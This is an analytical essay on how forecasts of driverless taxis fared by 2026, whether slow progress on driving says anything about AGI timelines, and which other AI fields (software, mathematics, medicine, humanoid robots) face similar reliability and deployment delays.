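The table shows when Waymo opened its service in each city to everyone, according to Waymo's *Florida's New Way to Ride* (2026) and its later posts on Nashville, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa. The last column leaves out Orlando because it is not one of the 50 largest cities.

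| Date | Cities opened to everyone | Total | Total without Orlando |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2025 | Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta | 5 | 5 |
| April 2026 | Miami, Orlando | 7 | 6 |
| June 25, 2026 | Nashville | 8 | 7 |
| August 4, 2026 | Dallas | 9 | 8 |
| August 20, 2026 | Houston | 10 | 9 |
| October 14, 2026 | San Antonio, San Diego, Tampa | 13 | 12 |

Waymo therefore passed ten on August 20 if Orlando counts, and on October 14 if it doesn't. That was seven to nine months after Christiano's median, a small error for a forecast of this kind. The count includes Austin and Atlanta, where Uber may send a human driver instead. If service limited to invited riders counts, Waymo reached ten of the 50 largest cities in April 2026, when it admitted its first passengers in Nashville.

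When a reader asked, Christiano said he would bet at even odds on ten cities qualifying by July 2028, and he would have won almost two years early. Only one city clearly qualified when he made this forecast. A few months later, Cruise lost its permits and many commentators decided that the skeptics had been right.

He also gave a median of about three and a half years for a harder version, in which the cars could handle more than half of each city's commutes, a condition of some of his original bets. That median falls in early 2027, and Waymo doesn't publish the figures needed to check the forecast.

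### Which reasons held up

A forecaster can get a date right for the wrong reason, or miss it despite understanding the problem. The skeptics' strongest argument was about edge cases, the rare situations that delayed the first services and still cause trouble now that thousands of cars are on the road. In May 2026, Waymo took its cars off freeways after several safety incidents. On July 4, its cars caused traffic jams lasting hours across the north of San Francisco when crowds gathered to watch fireworks near the Golden Gate Bridge, according to Brooks. In November, California's DMV barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways after problems at roadworks.

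Companies could start a service before solving edge cases. Waymo began on easier streets and relied on remote help, roughly as Templeton had suggested in 2017. Brooks predicted that driverless taxis would not serve every street in his old neighborhood in Cambridge, Massachusetts, before 2035, and he may still be right.

He was also right that the services would spread slowly from place to place. In 2018 he expected them to start in parts of certain cities, perhaps only at certain hours and in good weather. Cruise's first paid service in San Francisco ran from about 10:30 at night until 5 in the morning and closed in bad weather. Lambert reported that even when Waymo added nearly 250 square miles in a week in October 2026, the additions were in separate areas of five cities. Waymo's first riders in Denver came only that September, when *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major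 US cities* (Compton, 2026) put the total at 14 cities. Denver's winters will test the cars in heavy snow, which none of Waymo's first ten cities commonly gets.

Brooks based this expectation on how slowly people had adopted earlier technologies. Engineers defined IPv6, a new addressing system for the internet, in 1996 because the old one was running out of addresses. It faced no technical obstacles, but at the end of 2017 it carried only 2 to 20 percent of traffic, depending on the type. Brooks wrote that his usual methods would have led him to expect everyone to be using it by about 2010.

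Brooks's claim that the roads would have to change has done much worse. He wrote in 2018 that driverless cars would spread through areas set aside for them, "without any human driven cars in that vicinity". In 2019 he told a reader that autonomous cars would come "by modifying our infrastructure". Waymo instead put its cars into ordinary traffic on unmodified streets. Brooks expected the first reserved lane to be on Highway 101 between San Francisco and Silicon Valley, but by the end of 2025 Waymo was carrying passengers on parts of that freeway alongside human drivers. Changes to the roads might still help, since Waymo later had to stop driving there after problems with roadworks, but they have not been necessary for a large taxi service.

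This mistake probably explains why Brooks's 2032 date was so far off. A reader had pointed out that mobile phones transformed communication within about 30 years. Brooks replied that people could add phones to what they already had, while cities would have to take space from someone to make room for driverless cars. He expected an "ugly" political fight in every city. Most of those fights never had to happen because the cars could share the streets.

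Shladover also misjudged where the cars would first succeed, since his list of early Level 4 uses left out taxis on city streets. Pratt did better, suggesting in 2017 that ride services might be the best way to start.

The optimists were right on the central technical question, since computers can drive on ordinary city streets among people who make no special allowance for them. They were wrong about when, usually by several years, and most were also wrong about who would own the cars. Musk promised that private owners would be able to sleep on the way to work, but ordinary customers still can't buy a car that drives itself unsupervised. The business that worked was a taxi fleet whose owner maps the area, cleans the cars and employs people to help the cars.

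Urmson was right in 2019 that small deployments would come within five years, but he also expected tens of thousands of vehicles in that time. Even in late 2026, Waymo and Tesla together had only about 5,000 driverless taxis in the United States. When a reader quoted Urmson to him, Brooks correctly predicted that the industry would not go from no such cars to tens of thousands by 2021.

### Tesla since January 2026

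In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, Brooks named Waymo and Zoox as the companies that would decide the future of self-driving cars in the United States, and added, "No one else matters." In January 2026 he wrote that Tesla had only "a facade of being operational" and was "not on a path to becoming a real service".

He had good evidence at the time. Every paying passenger in Austin rode with a Tesla employee in the car. Musk had said in October 2025 the Austin fleet would grow to 500 cars by the end of the year, but a month later he said only that it would double, which meant about 60. Musk had also promised to expand to six more cities by then, and by Brooks's count he had reached none of them.

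Within months, the dismissal looked wrong. By late August most or all of the Austin cars probably no longer had monitors, and by November Tesla's service covered eight cities in Texas and Florida, including three of the six Musk had promised for 2025 (Dallas, Houston and Miami). Brooks had also written that Tesla was "years away from any realistic deployment" of a taxi without a steering wheel. The Cybercab began carrying passengers in Austin in September, though only in small numbers.

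In his July update, Brooks still maintained that all of Tesla's taxis had human drivers on board or "driving right behind in a chase car". If an employee in a chase car can intervene, that would be a serious objection, because the ride costs as much in labor as one in an ordinary taxi. Tesla's figure of one million unsupervised miles doesn't show how many were driven with a chase car following.

Brooks's prediction that only Waymo and Zoox matter runs until the end of 2035, so it hasn't failed yet. In September 2026, Tesla had about a tenth as many cars as Waymo and far less evidence that they were safe. But Brooks ranked Zoox second, and wrote in July that its San Francisco service was still "not really available to the public". By November, Tesla was operating in more cities than Zoox. Brooks was right to distrust Musk's dates, but he was too quick to conclude from them that Tesla would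 never have a real service.

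## Does slow progress on driving show that general AI is far off?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI that can do roughly the full range of human mental work. Some researchers expected it within ten years. In May 2019, Brooks replied in *AGI Has Been Delayed* that AGI was a long way off, because even driverless cars would take decades and AGI had to be harder.

### The lower-bound argument

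His reasoning has four steps:

1. An AGI could drive a car at least as well as a person.
2. A driverless car needs less than general intelligence.
3. Urmson, who had led Google's project, expects driverless cars to take 30 to 50 years.
4. AGI is therefore at least that far away.

Brooks called driving a "lower bound" on human-level intelligence. If every AGI can drive, AGI can't arrive before driving does:

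date of AGI ≥ date of driving ≥ 2019 + 30 = 2049

Several readers objected that cities could get driverless cars sooner by changing the roads. Brooks answered that this was irrelevant because he was comparing AGI with cars that can drive anywhere on existing roads.

Brooks's argument conflicts with only some of the forecasts he was criticizing. Urmson's range of 2049 to 2069 rules out the futurist Ray Kurzweil's date of 2029. It also rules out human-level AI within five to ten years, which 37 percent of respondents at a 2018 conference expected. But 18 experts whom the writer Martin Ford surveyed for a book gave an average date of 2099, well after Urmson's range ends. Brooks still called them "wildly optimistic", which follows only if AGI is much harder than driving. He believed it was, but didn't try to measure the difference. His own answer to Ford was 2200. He later changed it to 2300,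 and told a reader he had picked that year to show how inane such predictions are.

The second step matters less than it seems. Waymo's taxis have since shown that Level 4 driving doesn't require full AGI, and Brooks wasn't sure whether Level 5 does. If it did, Level 5 and AGI would arrive together, and the lower bound would still hold. The argument therefore depends on what Urmson meant and on whether an AGI must be able to drive.

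### What Urmson meant by "30 to 50 years"

Brooks took Urmson's figure from a magazine article that didn't mention the small deployments Urmson expected first, within five years. Urmson gave both forecasts in The Verge's *How long will it take to phase in driverless cars?* when asked whether driverless cars were really going to happen.

He told Slate much the same that June, in an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?*. He expected a few hundred or a few thousand vehicles within five years, and called this the "zero-to-one moment of proving that the technology actually works". His estimate of 30 to 50 years was for the cars to be everywhere.

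In July he gave more detail in the *Chris Urmson* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. He was "pretty confident" that 10,000 driverless vehicles would be on the road within ten years. He thought the decisive moment would come when a car could operate continuously on public roads without a safety driver. In his view, the work was partly science until then and would be engineering and commercialization afterwards.

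Urmson was therefore mostly describing how long self-driving cars would take to spread after someone had made them work. If only the invention counts, the lower bound of his forecast is about 2024, which has already passed.

When a reader quoted similar remarks to Brooks, he insisted that Urmson was "clear" that Level 5 was 30 to 50 years away. In the Verge interview, Urmson mentions Level 5 only together with Level 4, as cars a passenger could sleep in, and gives no separate date. Brooks's reading has some support, because self-driving cars can't be everywhere until they can handle places that were too difficult for the first ones. On the podcast, Urmson said that edging through a crowd leaving a concert was "further down the technology pipeline". His 30 to 50 years therefore included some time for further invention, but he didn't say how much.

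Brooks himself drew the same distinction in August 2026, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*. He wrote that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Software then typically needs 20 years or more to spread, hardware needs longer, and changing the whole economy takes over 50 years of large-scale use. In 2019 he confused two of these time scales by using the time cars need to spread to estimate when someone will invent AGI. He can still argue that AGI, once invented, would take decades to change the economy.

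Urmson's forecast also assumed no sudden advance in AI. When asked on the Lex Fridman Podcast what would speed up his work most, he chose a perfect model of what is happening around the car and what will happen in the next five seconds, which he said "would accelerate things pretty dramatically". Research that led to AGI might well produce such a model along the way. Someone who expects AGI in 2035 can therefore accept that an AGI must be able to drive, and conclude that cars will drive themselves everywhere by 2035. So the lower bound is persuasive only to people who already trust the forecast for cars more than the forecast for AGI.

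### Whether an AGI has to be able to drive

One reader asked Brooks whether an AGI would have to be able to drive, since driving seems closer to a reflex than to reasoning. Brooks answered that a system that can't do what humans can be taught to do "is not as general as a human, so it is not AGI". This makes the first step true by definition. The definition is reasonable, because most people can learn to drive as teenagers, but it means the conclusion applies only to an AI that can drive.

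Much of what people want to know about the future of AI doesn't depend on driving. An AI that could do all the desk work of accountants, programmers, lawyers and mathematicians but couldn't drive a car would transform office work, even though Brooks would say it wasn't AGI. When Level 5 cars arrive doesn't limit when such a system could appear. Brooks also used the delay to question whether AGI could threaten humanity "any time soon", but an AI could do great harm without meeting his definition.

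*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) argues that a system can be intelligent without knowing anything about the physical world. If so, failing to drive would show only that an AI is less general than a person, not that it lacks intelligence. The paper also argues that an AI could in theory learn physical intuition without a body, though a body would make this much easier. This partly supports Brooks, because it suggests that even an AI trained without a body could learn to drive.

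The first AGI might also be too slow to drive until engineers made it faster, even if it understood every traffic situation. A model in a data center could take a minute to interpret a confusing junction, while a car often has less than a second. Waymo already has to shrink its networks to fit them in a car.

### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks that are easy for people are often hard for computers, and vice versa. An AI might therefore master advanced mathematics before driving, even though most adults find driving easier. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was fairly easy to make a computer play checkers like an adult, but difficult or impossible to make it see and move like a one-year-old. He argued that sight and movement feel effortless to people, despite being complicated, because animals have been evolving these skills for hundreds of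 millions of years. Abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old, and it may feel hard only because humans are still bad at it. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) compares multiplying ten-digit numbers, which computers could do in the 1950s, with outlining each cat in a photograph, which they could not do as well as people until the 2010s.

Brooks helped develop this idea in the 1980s. It counts against using his driving argument to judge AI in general, because it suggests driving could be one of the last things an AI learns.

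But the paradox is not a reliable law. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. AI researchers concentrate on tasks that are hard for either people or computers but not both. They pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Including those tasks might make the pattern disappear. Computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning made rapid progress on it around 2012.

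Erdil makes the weaker claim that a task's difficulty for humans is at best loosely related to its difficulty for AI. If that is right, slow progress on driving is little evidence of how soon AI will master mathematics or programming.

### Driving, mathematics and software in 2026

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had made 80 years earlier. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Four points, for example, can form five such pairs if they make two equilateral triangles that share a side. Erdős conjectured that for large numbers of points, the greatest possible number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. The model showed that it can grow faster than that. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* that nine outside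 mathematicians checked the proof.

By July, someone using the AI model Fable had also found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about when certain algebraic formulas can be reversed. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample was very quick to check but highly unlikely to be found by trying possibilities one after another.

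The same month, the programmer Jarred Sumner described in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how he moved Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of Zig, and the move took 11 days, with one engineer supervising Anthropic's model Claude.

AI produced research-level mathematics and rewrote a very large program before it reached Level 5, which means driving anywhere, but after it could run a driverless taxi in one suburb. No car could drive everywhere when these results appeared, or at the end of November, when Waymo was keeping its taxis off freeways. Waymo's cars had been carrying the public without safety drivers since 2020, and AI had not mastered all of mathematics and software by then.

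The comparison also has to account for human help. An engineer supervised Sumner's rewrite of Bun, while Waymo had about one remote agent on duty for every 43 cars. By the strict rule Brooks applies to taxis, the rewrite wasn't autonomous either. Disproving a conjecture is also only part of a mathematician's job, just as driving around Phoenix is only part of what a human driver can do.

These results don't undermine Brooks's conclusion about AGI as he defines it, since a model that can't drive doesn't qualify. But they are evidence against using driving to judge how fast the rest of AI is progressing. Brooks came close to doing this in a passage that Hiltzik quotes, where he compared the "hubris" about self-driving cars at the start of 2018 with the hubris in 2023 about ChatGPT as a step toward AGI. AI models were settling open problems in mathematics three years after 2023, whereas Tesla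 still had nothing that could drive unsupervised three years after Musk promised a drive from Los Angeles to New York.

Paul Christiano wrote in 2023, after losing his bets on robotaxis, that driving could easily be as hard for an AI as engineering or science, because humans evolved to be excellent at perceiving the world and reacting quickly. Engineers can also test their work and fix mistakes before anyone relies on it, which a driver can't do in traffic.

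Narayanan likewise thinks AI improves fastest where it gets immediate and accurate feedback, as in chess. In January 2026 he wrote that AI reasoning good enough to replace experts in open-ended fields such as law and scientific research was "still very much unsolved". The mathematical results that followed weaken his claim about research, but mathematics is unusual because a proof can be checked line by line. Lawyers have no comparable way to check an argument, so success in mathematics may not carry over to law.

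### The delivery truck on the hill

Brooks has a better argument than the one about dates. It starts with a Waymo that kept trying to squeeze past a FedEx truck outside his house. The truck was facing uphill, and Brooks writes that any human driver would have realized it would never back down the hill and would eventually drive up it. A driver works this out by combining ordinary knowledge about trucks, hills and deliveries, very little of which is about how to steer or brake.

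A reader of his 2019 essay gave a similar example. A 16-year-old on his first drive alone sees a soccer ball roll into the street and brakes, because a child may run after it. In winter he sees a large snowball roll out from a yard where children are building snowmen. He drives over it, because he doesn't expect a child to chase a snowball. He has probably never practiced either situation.

On this view, a car that gets such cases wrong lacks a general ability to make sense of new situations, which more driving training alone would not supply. That ability is much of what people mean by general intelligence. Brooks finds the same gap in robots. A nine-year-old could do most of a delivery driver's job if the packages were lighter, including climbing unfamiliar stairs and working the handle of a drop-off bin she has never seen. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that no laboratory had demonstrated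 a robot doing anything close to this.

Success in mathematics doesn't show that an AI has this ability. Erdős stated his problem exactly, nothing changed while the model worked on it, and a failed attempt hurt nobody. The car on the hill had to notice, without being told, that a load was sticking out past the truck and that waiting for the truck to move was pointless. Brooks also accepts that AI coding assistants have made "real progress", but calls programming a narrow field.

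This is a good reason not to treat a mathematical breakthrough as proof that AGI has arrived. It is weaker evidence that AGI is far away, because the car and the mathematical model are different systems. The incident shows a limit of Waymo's software in November 2025, not how the best general-purpose model would have interpreted the same camera images with a minute to think. Such models can explain in words why a child might chase a ball but not a snowball. Using that knowledge to drive safely, within a second, is a separate problem, which Waymo is working on with the network it trained using Gemini.

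Future incidents could help show whether the cars mainly lack experience or general understanding. If they mainly lack experience, failures like the one on the hill should become rarer as Waymo's cars drive more miles. Otherwise, more miles should help much less, and the failures should continue until companies put more capable general models in the cars.

### Why robotaxis aren't everywhere if AGI is near

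People who doubt that AGI is close often point out that they still can't hail a robotaxi wherever they are. Driving seems narrow enough for AI to master well before it masters everything else, so they argue that if AGI were coming by 2030 or 2035, cars that can drive anywhere should already exist.

Robotaxis have spread slowly partly because they need more than intelligence. If a perfect driving program appeared tomorrow, Waymo would still have only about 4,500 cars, and New York would still have no rules for a driverless service. Companies would have to build vehicles and depots before most people could take a ride, whereas anyone with a phone can use a new chatbot the day it comes out. Failures in places where robotaxis are allowed to drive, such as freeway roadworks, are therefore better evidence of the technology's limits than the lack of service elsewhere.

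The question is also based on the assumption that AI will solve driving long before it reaches AGI, which the results of 2026 make less certain. The field can also change a lot in ten years or so. At the end of 2011, no deep neural network had yet won the ImageNet contest, and within a decade cars using such networks were carrying passengers around Phoenix. The lack of an obvious path to AGI today is therefore a poor reason to be sure that AGI is far away, though this doesn't show that it is near.

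The lack of Level 5 cars is still some evidence, and an invented example shows how much depends on the assumed order. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 percent chance of AGI within ten years. She also thinks that cars would still be unable to drive everywhere today with a probability of 60 percent if AGI is that near, and 90 percent if it isn't. Taking the state of the cars into account, her estimate should become:

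(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 22 percent

If she were instead almost certain that driving comes well before AGI, she might replace the 60 percent with 10, and her estimate would fall to under 5 percent. The same fact about cars can justify a small or large change in her estimate, depending on what she believes about the order, and evidence about cars alone isn't enough to confirm that belief.

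Christiano's experience with self-driving cars made him only slightly more cautious about AI. In 2023 he gave about a 30 percent chance that, by July 2033, there would be transformative AI, meaning AI with as much economic impact as cheap simulations of human experts. He said this experience had not made him cautious enough to go lower. He had spent thousands of hours studying AI, far more than on the cars. Engineers working on driverless cars had thought him too optimistic about them, while the AGI researchers he most respected thought 30 percent was too low. The experts' opposite reactions are a reason to treat the two cases separately, although people who choose to work on AGI may be the ones who already expect it soon.

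## Which other kinds of AI are likely to repeat the delay?

Driverless cars were late because driving combines several difficulties. A single mistake can kill, and the car has to act before anyone can check its decision. Serving more passengers also requires more vehicles, and the law has to allow them on the streets where they operate. Other uses of AI share these difficulties to very different degrees, so comparing them one difficulty at a time is more useful than asking whether AI in general is slow to arrive.

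### Karpathy's "march of nines"

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, expects much of AI to follow the same pattern. He explained why in an October 2025 interview, Dwarkesh Patel's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. In about 2014, a friend who worked on Google's cars took him for a drive around Palo Alto. The car drove perfectly, and Karpathy thought the technology was very close. More than ten years later, he described self-driving cars as "nowhere near done".

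He calls the work in between a "march of nines". A 90 percent success rate is one nine, which is enough for a demonstration, 99 percent is two, and 99.9 percent is three. Each extra nine makes failures ten times rarer, and Karpathy says each nine takes about the same amount of work. He recalled, though he wasn't sure of the number, that Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there.

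If each tenfold improvement takes *t* years, the time a company needs is:

*t* × log₁₀(target miles per error / current miles per error)

Suppose a car makes one dangerous error every 1,000 miles, and its maker wants one every 100 million. The car must become 100,000 times better, which means improving tenfold five times. If each tenfold improvement takes two years, the work takes ten years.

| Years of work | Miles per dangerous error |
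|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 100,000 |
| 6 | 1 million |
| 8 | 10 million |
| 10 | 100 million |

After four years of work, a passenger who rides 5,000 miles a year would see a dangerous error about once every 20 years. The car would seem finished to that passenger, although its maker still had six years of work ahead. This helps explain how Karpathy and many executives could take a flawless ride as a sign that the car was nearly ready.

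Two years per nine is consistent with Karpathy's memory of Tesla, which implies 1.7 to 2.5 years. But his rule that every nine takes the same amount of work is an impression, not a measurement. Even if the rule is right, a company with more engineers or better tools can do that work faster.

Karpathy argues that production software, meaning programs that many people depend on, has the same problem because a mistake can open a security hole and leak millions of people's Social Security numbers. He makes an exception for "vibe coding", in which people let an AI write a program without looking closely at the result, because little depends on such programs.

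Patel objected that a human driver makes a mistake only about once in seven years, and that a coding agent (an AI that writes and edits programs by itself) would be very hard to release if it had to match that rate. He conceded that an agent writes code constantly, so it would finish seven years' worth of work much sooner. Karpathy added that software could be harder than driving in some ways, because it covers a far wider range of tasks.

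He expected it to take about a decade before companies could use agents as they would an employee or an intern. He did not calculate this figure. He had watched AI predictions for some 15 years, thought the remaining problems were solvable but difficult, and said that on average it "just feels like a decade". He described himself as optimistic about the technology and blamed many of the shorter forecasts on companies' need to raise money.

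### Slow adoption where errors are costly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a broader reason to expect delays in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They separate the invention of an AI method from the development of products that use it, people's decisions to adopt those products, and the changes in organizations and laws that follow. They expect the whole process to take decades, as it did with electricity.

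Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains that the stages also depend on each other. Developers can't build a product before someone invents the method, but they can't improve it much without learning how it fails in use. This conflicts with scenarios in which a laboratory develops a superhuman AI with little outside contact.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that became better than any human at chess by playing against itself. Car developers relied on a similar cycle, in which better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data for improving the software. AlphaZero trained in hours, but the cars took more than two decades because safety limited how much more driving a company could risk each time.

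A bad chess move harms no one, but IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, by a former adviser to the US road-safety agency, links automotive AI to at least 25 deaths in the United States, including deaths involving cars with a human driver at the wheel.

In medicine, Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is a tool that the health-records company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Doctors often prescribe them because they suspect sepsis, so in old records the tool was partly "predicting" what someone had already noticed. That clue was missing when the tool had to give a warning first, so the tests were easier than the real task,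 as they were for many early driverless cars.

Narayanan and Kapoor had also studied about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what people will do or what will happen to them, such as who will commit a crime or which children are at risk of abuse. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which supervises medical devices, often enforce this caution. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that adoption will stay slow wherever errors have serious consequences.

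"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that adoption will be fairly slow elsewhere too, because people have to change how they work. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it was used for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours. Electric power took nearly 40 years to raise productivity noticeably after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, because factory owners had to rearrange their buildings and staff to benefit much from it.

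The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that adoption is slow in safety-critical fields, and that AI can be capable without being reliable. It objects that Narayanan and Kapoor use these points to play down how much change AI will bring. A slow start does not imply a small effect, as their own example of electricity shows. Their argument is most useful for predicting which fields will move first. Developers learn faster where a failed attempt does little harm than where it can injure someone.

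### Checking work before anyone relies on it

Paul Christiano lost his bets on robotaxis, but he thinks it is a mistake to conclude that reliability will hold back AI everywhere. Driving depends unusually heavily on vigilance, even for humans. Most minutes behind the wheel are easy, and the driver's main job is to avoid a serious mistake in the few that aren't. But software engineers can think about their code and test it before anyone uses it. He adds that in many jobs, the exceptional moments matter more as opportunities than as chances to make a mistake.

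An invented example shows how much this can reduce the number of nines an AI needs. Suppose a programmer has 100 tasks that would each take five hours, or 500 hours in all. An AI does 90 of them correctly, and checking each result takes 20 minutes. The programmer spends about 33 hours checking and 50 hours redoing the ten failures, so an AI with only one nine saves five-sixths of the programmer's time.

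A self-driving car that is 90% reliable saves its driver no time. She can't review its driving afterward and undo the mistakes, so she has to watch the road for the whole trip, as Level 2 requires. A taxi company likewise saves nothing on labor until it can remove the safety driver.

An even higher failure rate is acceptable in mathematics. If an AI fails to prove 99 conjectures but proves the hundredth, and a program can tell correct proofs from incorrect ones, mathematicians gain a theorem and the failures do little harm.

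Christiano's point doesn't fully answer Karpathy, because some errors get past the tests. Suppose one AI-written change in 100 contains a serious flaw, and tests and human reviewers catch 99 of every 100 flaws. One change in 10,000 then reaches customers with a serious flaw, which is four nines of reliability, two from the AI and two from the checks. A company that makes 10,000 changes a month would still release about one serious flaw a month. It can often withdraw a faulty update within minutes, but that doesn't undo a leak of personal data.

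Christiano also accepts part of Karpathy's argument. He wrote in 2023 that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is much bigger than test scores suggest, and that this probably holds throughout machine learning. A reader of his post commented that people often get caught in this gap because they focus on one main obstacle, and once it is overcome, many smaller ones appear that nobody had planned for.

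The experience made Christiano only slightly more willing to start from skeptical assumptions. Over the same seven years he had made many other predictions about AI, and he thought he had been too pessimistic roughly as often as too optimistic.

### Computers, vehicles and permits

A driverless car also has to carry its computer. Another reader of Christiano's post estimated that a Tesla computer used 36 watts, or about 0.36 kilowatt-hours over ten hours of driving, from a 55 kilowatt-hour battery. If power use grows in proportion to computing power, a computer ten times as powerful would shorten the car's range by about 6 percent, and one 100 times as powerful by about 40 percent. The larger computers would also add thousands of dollars to the car's price.

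A company whose AI runs in a data center has far more freedom to make its model larger, and users can often wait a minute for a better answer. This removes one of the restrictions that slowed the development of self-driving cars. Karpathy agreed with Patel on this but added that serving huge numbers of office workers would still take an enormous amount of computing.

He also agreed that software can spread much faster than cars. "Bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world," he said. An AI company needs more computers as it gains customers, but it can give every customer the same model.

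Patel offered another reason to expect faster progress. Early self-driving teams had to work out how a computer could recognize objects and make sense of unfamiliar scenes, such as a person waving traffic away. Language models already have some of the general knowledge this requires, so using them in a new field might be more like moving a working robotaxi to a new city than inventing one. Karpathy was only partly persuaded, because he thought the models still made too many mistakes and nobody knew how much they really understood.

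The need for permission also differs by field. Robotaxis often need it state by state, while most software needs none. An FDA decision on a medical device applies across the United States, but each hospital still decides whether to use the device. Karpathy expects other kinds of AI to raise new legal and insurance questions. He also expects people to interfere with them, as some have by putting traffic cones on Waymo's cars.

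### Five fields compared

The table compares driving with four other fields. The entries are judgments about typical uses, and each field also has exceptions.

| | Driving | Humanoid robots | Medicine | Software | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can one error injure someone? | Yes | Yes, near people | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| Must the AI act within about a second? | Yes | Often | Rarely, except in surgery and emergencies | Rarely | No |
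| Can someone check its work first? | No | Rarely | Often, if a doctor has time | Usually | Yes |
| Must its computer fit in a machine? | Mostly | Partly | Rarely | No | No |
| Does each new user need a new machine? | Yes | Yes | Rarely | No | No |
| Does it need official permission? | Yes, often state by state | It must meet safety standards | Often | Rarely | No |

Humanoid robots have most of the features that delayed driverless cars, while AI for mathematics has almost none. If these features caused much of the delay, we should expect slow progress on humanoid robots and fast progress in AI for mathematics.

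Medicine is harder to classify because its tasks differ so much. An AI that suggests a diagnosis doesn't have to respond instantly, and a doctor can reject the suggestion, so it could be useful with relatively few nines of reliability. But Epic's tool shows that a doctor's review has limits, since someone who gets too many false alarms may stop paying attention. An AI that adjusted a patient's drugs overnight without supervision would be much more like a driverless car.

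The consequences of failure also vary within software. A program that sorts holiday photographs can fail without much harm, while one that controls a car's brakes has to meet the same standard as the rest of the car. Christiano's argument applies better to most software than to the most dangerous kinds.

### Software and mathematics in 2026

The large programming projects of 2026 support Christiano. When Jarred Sumner had Claude rewrite Bun in Rust, he already had a large set of automatic tests, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) calls a "crucial enabling factor". The tests were written in a third language, TypeScript, so the AI agents could run them on the new version and correct whatever failed. Rust's compiler also catches many of the kinds of memory error that occurred in the old version. The agents could therefore discover a mistake within minutes and try again. This is close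 to how AlphaZero learned and very unlike testing a car on a public road.

Rewriting a program is an unusually favorable case, because the old version shows what the new one should do. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes a project that started with no existing human-written code. In five months, three engineers directing the company's Codex agent produced about a million lines in roughly 1,500 separate changes. The line count measures how much the agent wrote, not how well the program works, but three people would be very unlikely to write that much by hand in that time.

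Engineers directed the work in both projects, so neither shows that an agent can replace an employee, which Karpathy expected to take a decade. They also don't show how many security flaws the new programs contain. But companies gained a great deal from agents that still needed supervision, much earlier than car makers could gain anything similar from cars that still needed safety drivers. The delay that Karpathy's comparison suggests has not occurred for programming of this kind.

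Mathematics has moved faster still. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 percent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, and helped solve long-standing open problems. Narayanan and Kapoor warn against relying on test scores. GPT-4 reportedly did better than about 90 percent of people on the bar exam, but that result revealed little about whether it could practice law. Their warning applies to the FrontierMath score but not to the open problems, because in mathematics a correct proof is the finished product.

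### Brooks on humanoid robots

Brooks thinks that makers of humanoid robots are repeating the mistakes of the car companies. He began building humanoids at MIT in 1992, and he notes that he used a slide in his 1998 talks with much the same sales pitch that companies make today. He predicts that the dexterity of robots in actual use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. He also predicts that walking humanoids will be too dangerous to work close to people unless someone invents new kinds of mechanical systems.

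Brooks argues that people can grasp things they can't see and handle several small objects at once in one hand, while the companies' videos mostly show a robot slowly pinching an object between two fingers. The companies plan to reach human dexterity through machine learning, but Brooks thinks they are collecting the wrong data and teaching the robots the wrong thing.

His argument about safety is partly physical. He estimates that the danger from a falling robot grows roughly with the cube of its weight, so a robot half as heavy would be about one-eighth as dangerous. Several companies now make lighter humanoids, but these can't carry much or steady an elderly person getting out of bed, which is one of the main jobs their makers intend for them. Factory robots also need an emergency button that cuts power to their motors, but a two-legged robot that loses power may fall on the person who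 pressed the button.

Brooks sees several similarities with driverless cars:

- Companies show videos of robots working by themselves, but people control the robots remotely in live demonstrations.
- The companies' plans for robots in homes also rely on remote operators.
- One chief executive has said that humanoids will be in 10 percent of American households by 2030.
- Brooks expects most of the early companies to close, and the rest to redefine the product.

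He thinks successful "humanoids" will have wheels for feet, sometimes three arms, and grippers or suction cups for hands. He compares this to how "self-driving car" came to mean a taxi instead of a family car.

The 2030 forecast looks at least as unlikely as Musk's million robotaxis. Ten percent of American households is roughly 13 million homes, while Waymo's fleet grew to about 4,500 cars in six years. But several founders of humanoid companies tried to lower expectations in a December 2025 Wall Street Journal report that Brooks quotes. Pras Velagapudi, the chief technology officer of Agility Robotics, said the company was still working out how to make a humanoid "that does useful work".

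Brooks can also misjudge how fast machines spread. He had made no specific prediction about SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, but he admits that its growth in launches surprised him. It had flown 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 by the start of 2026. This shows that even very complicated hardware can sometimes spread quickly.

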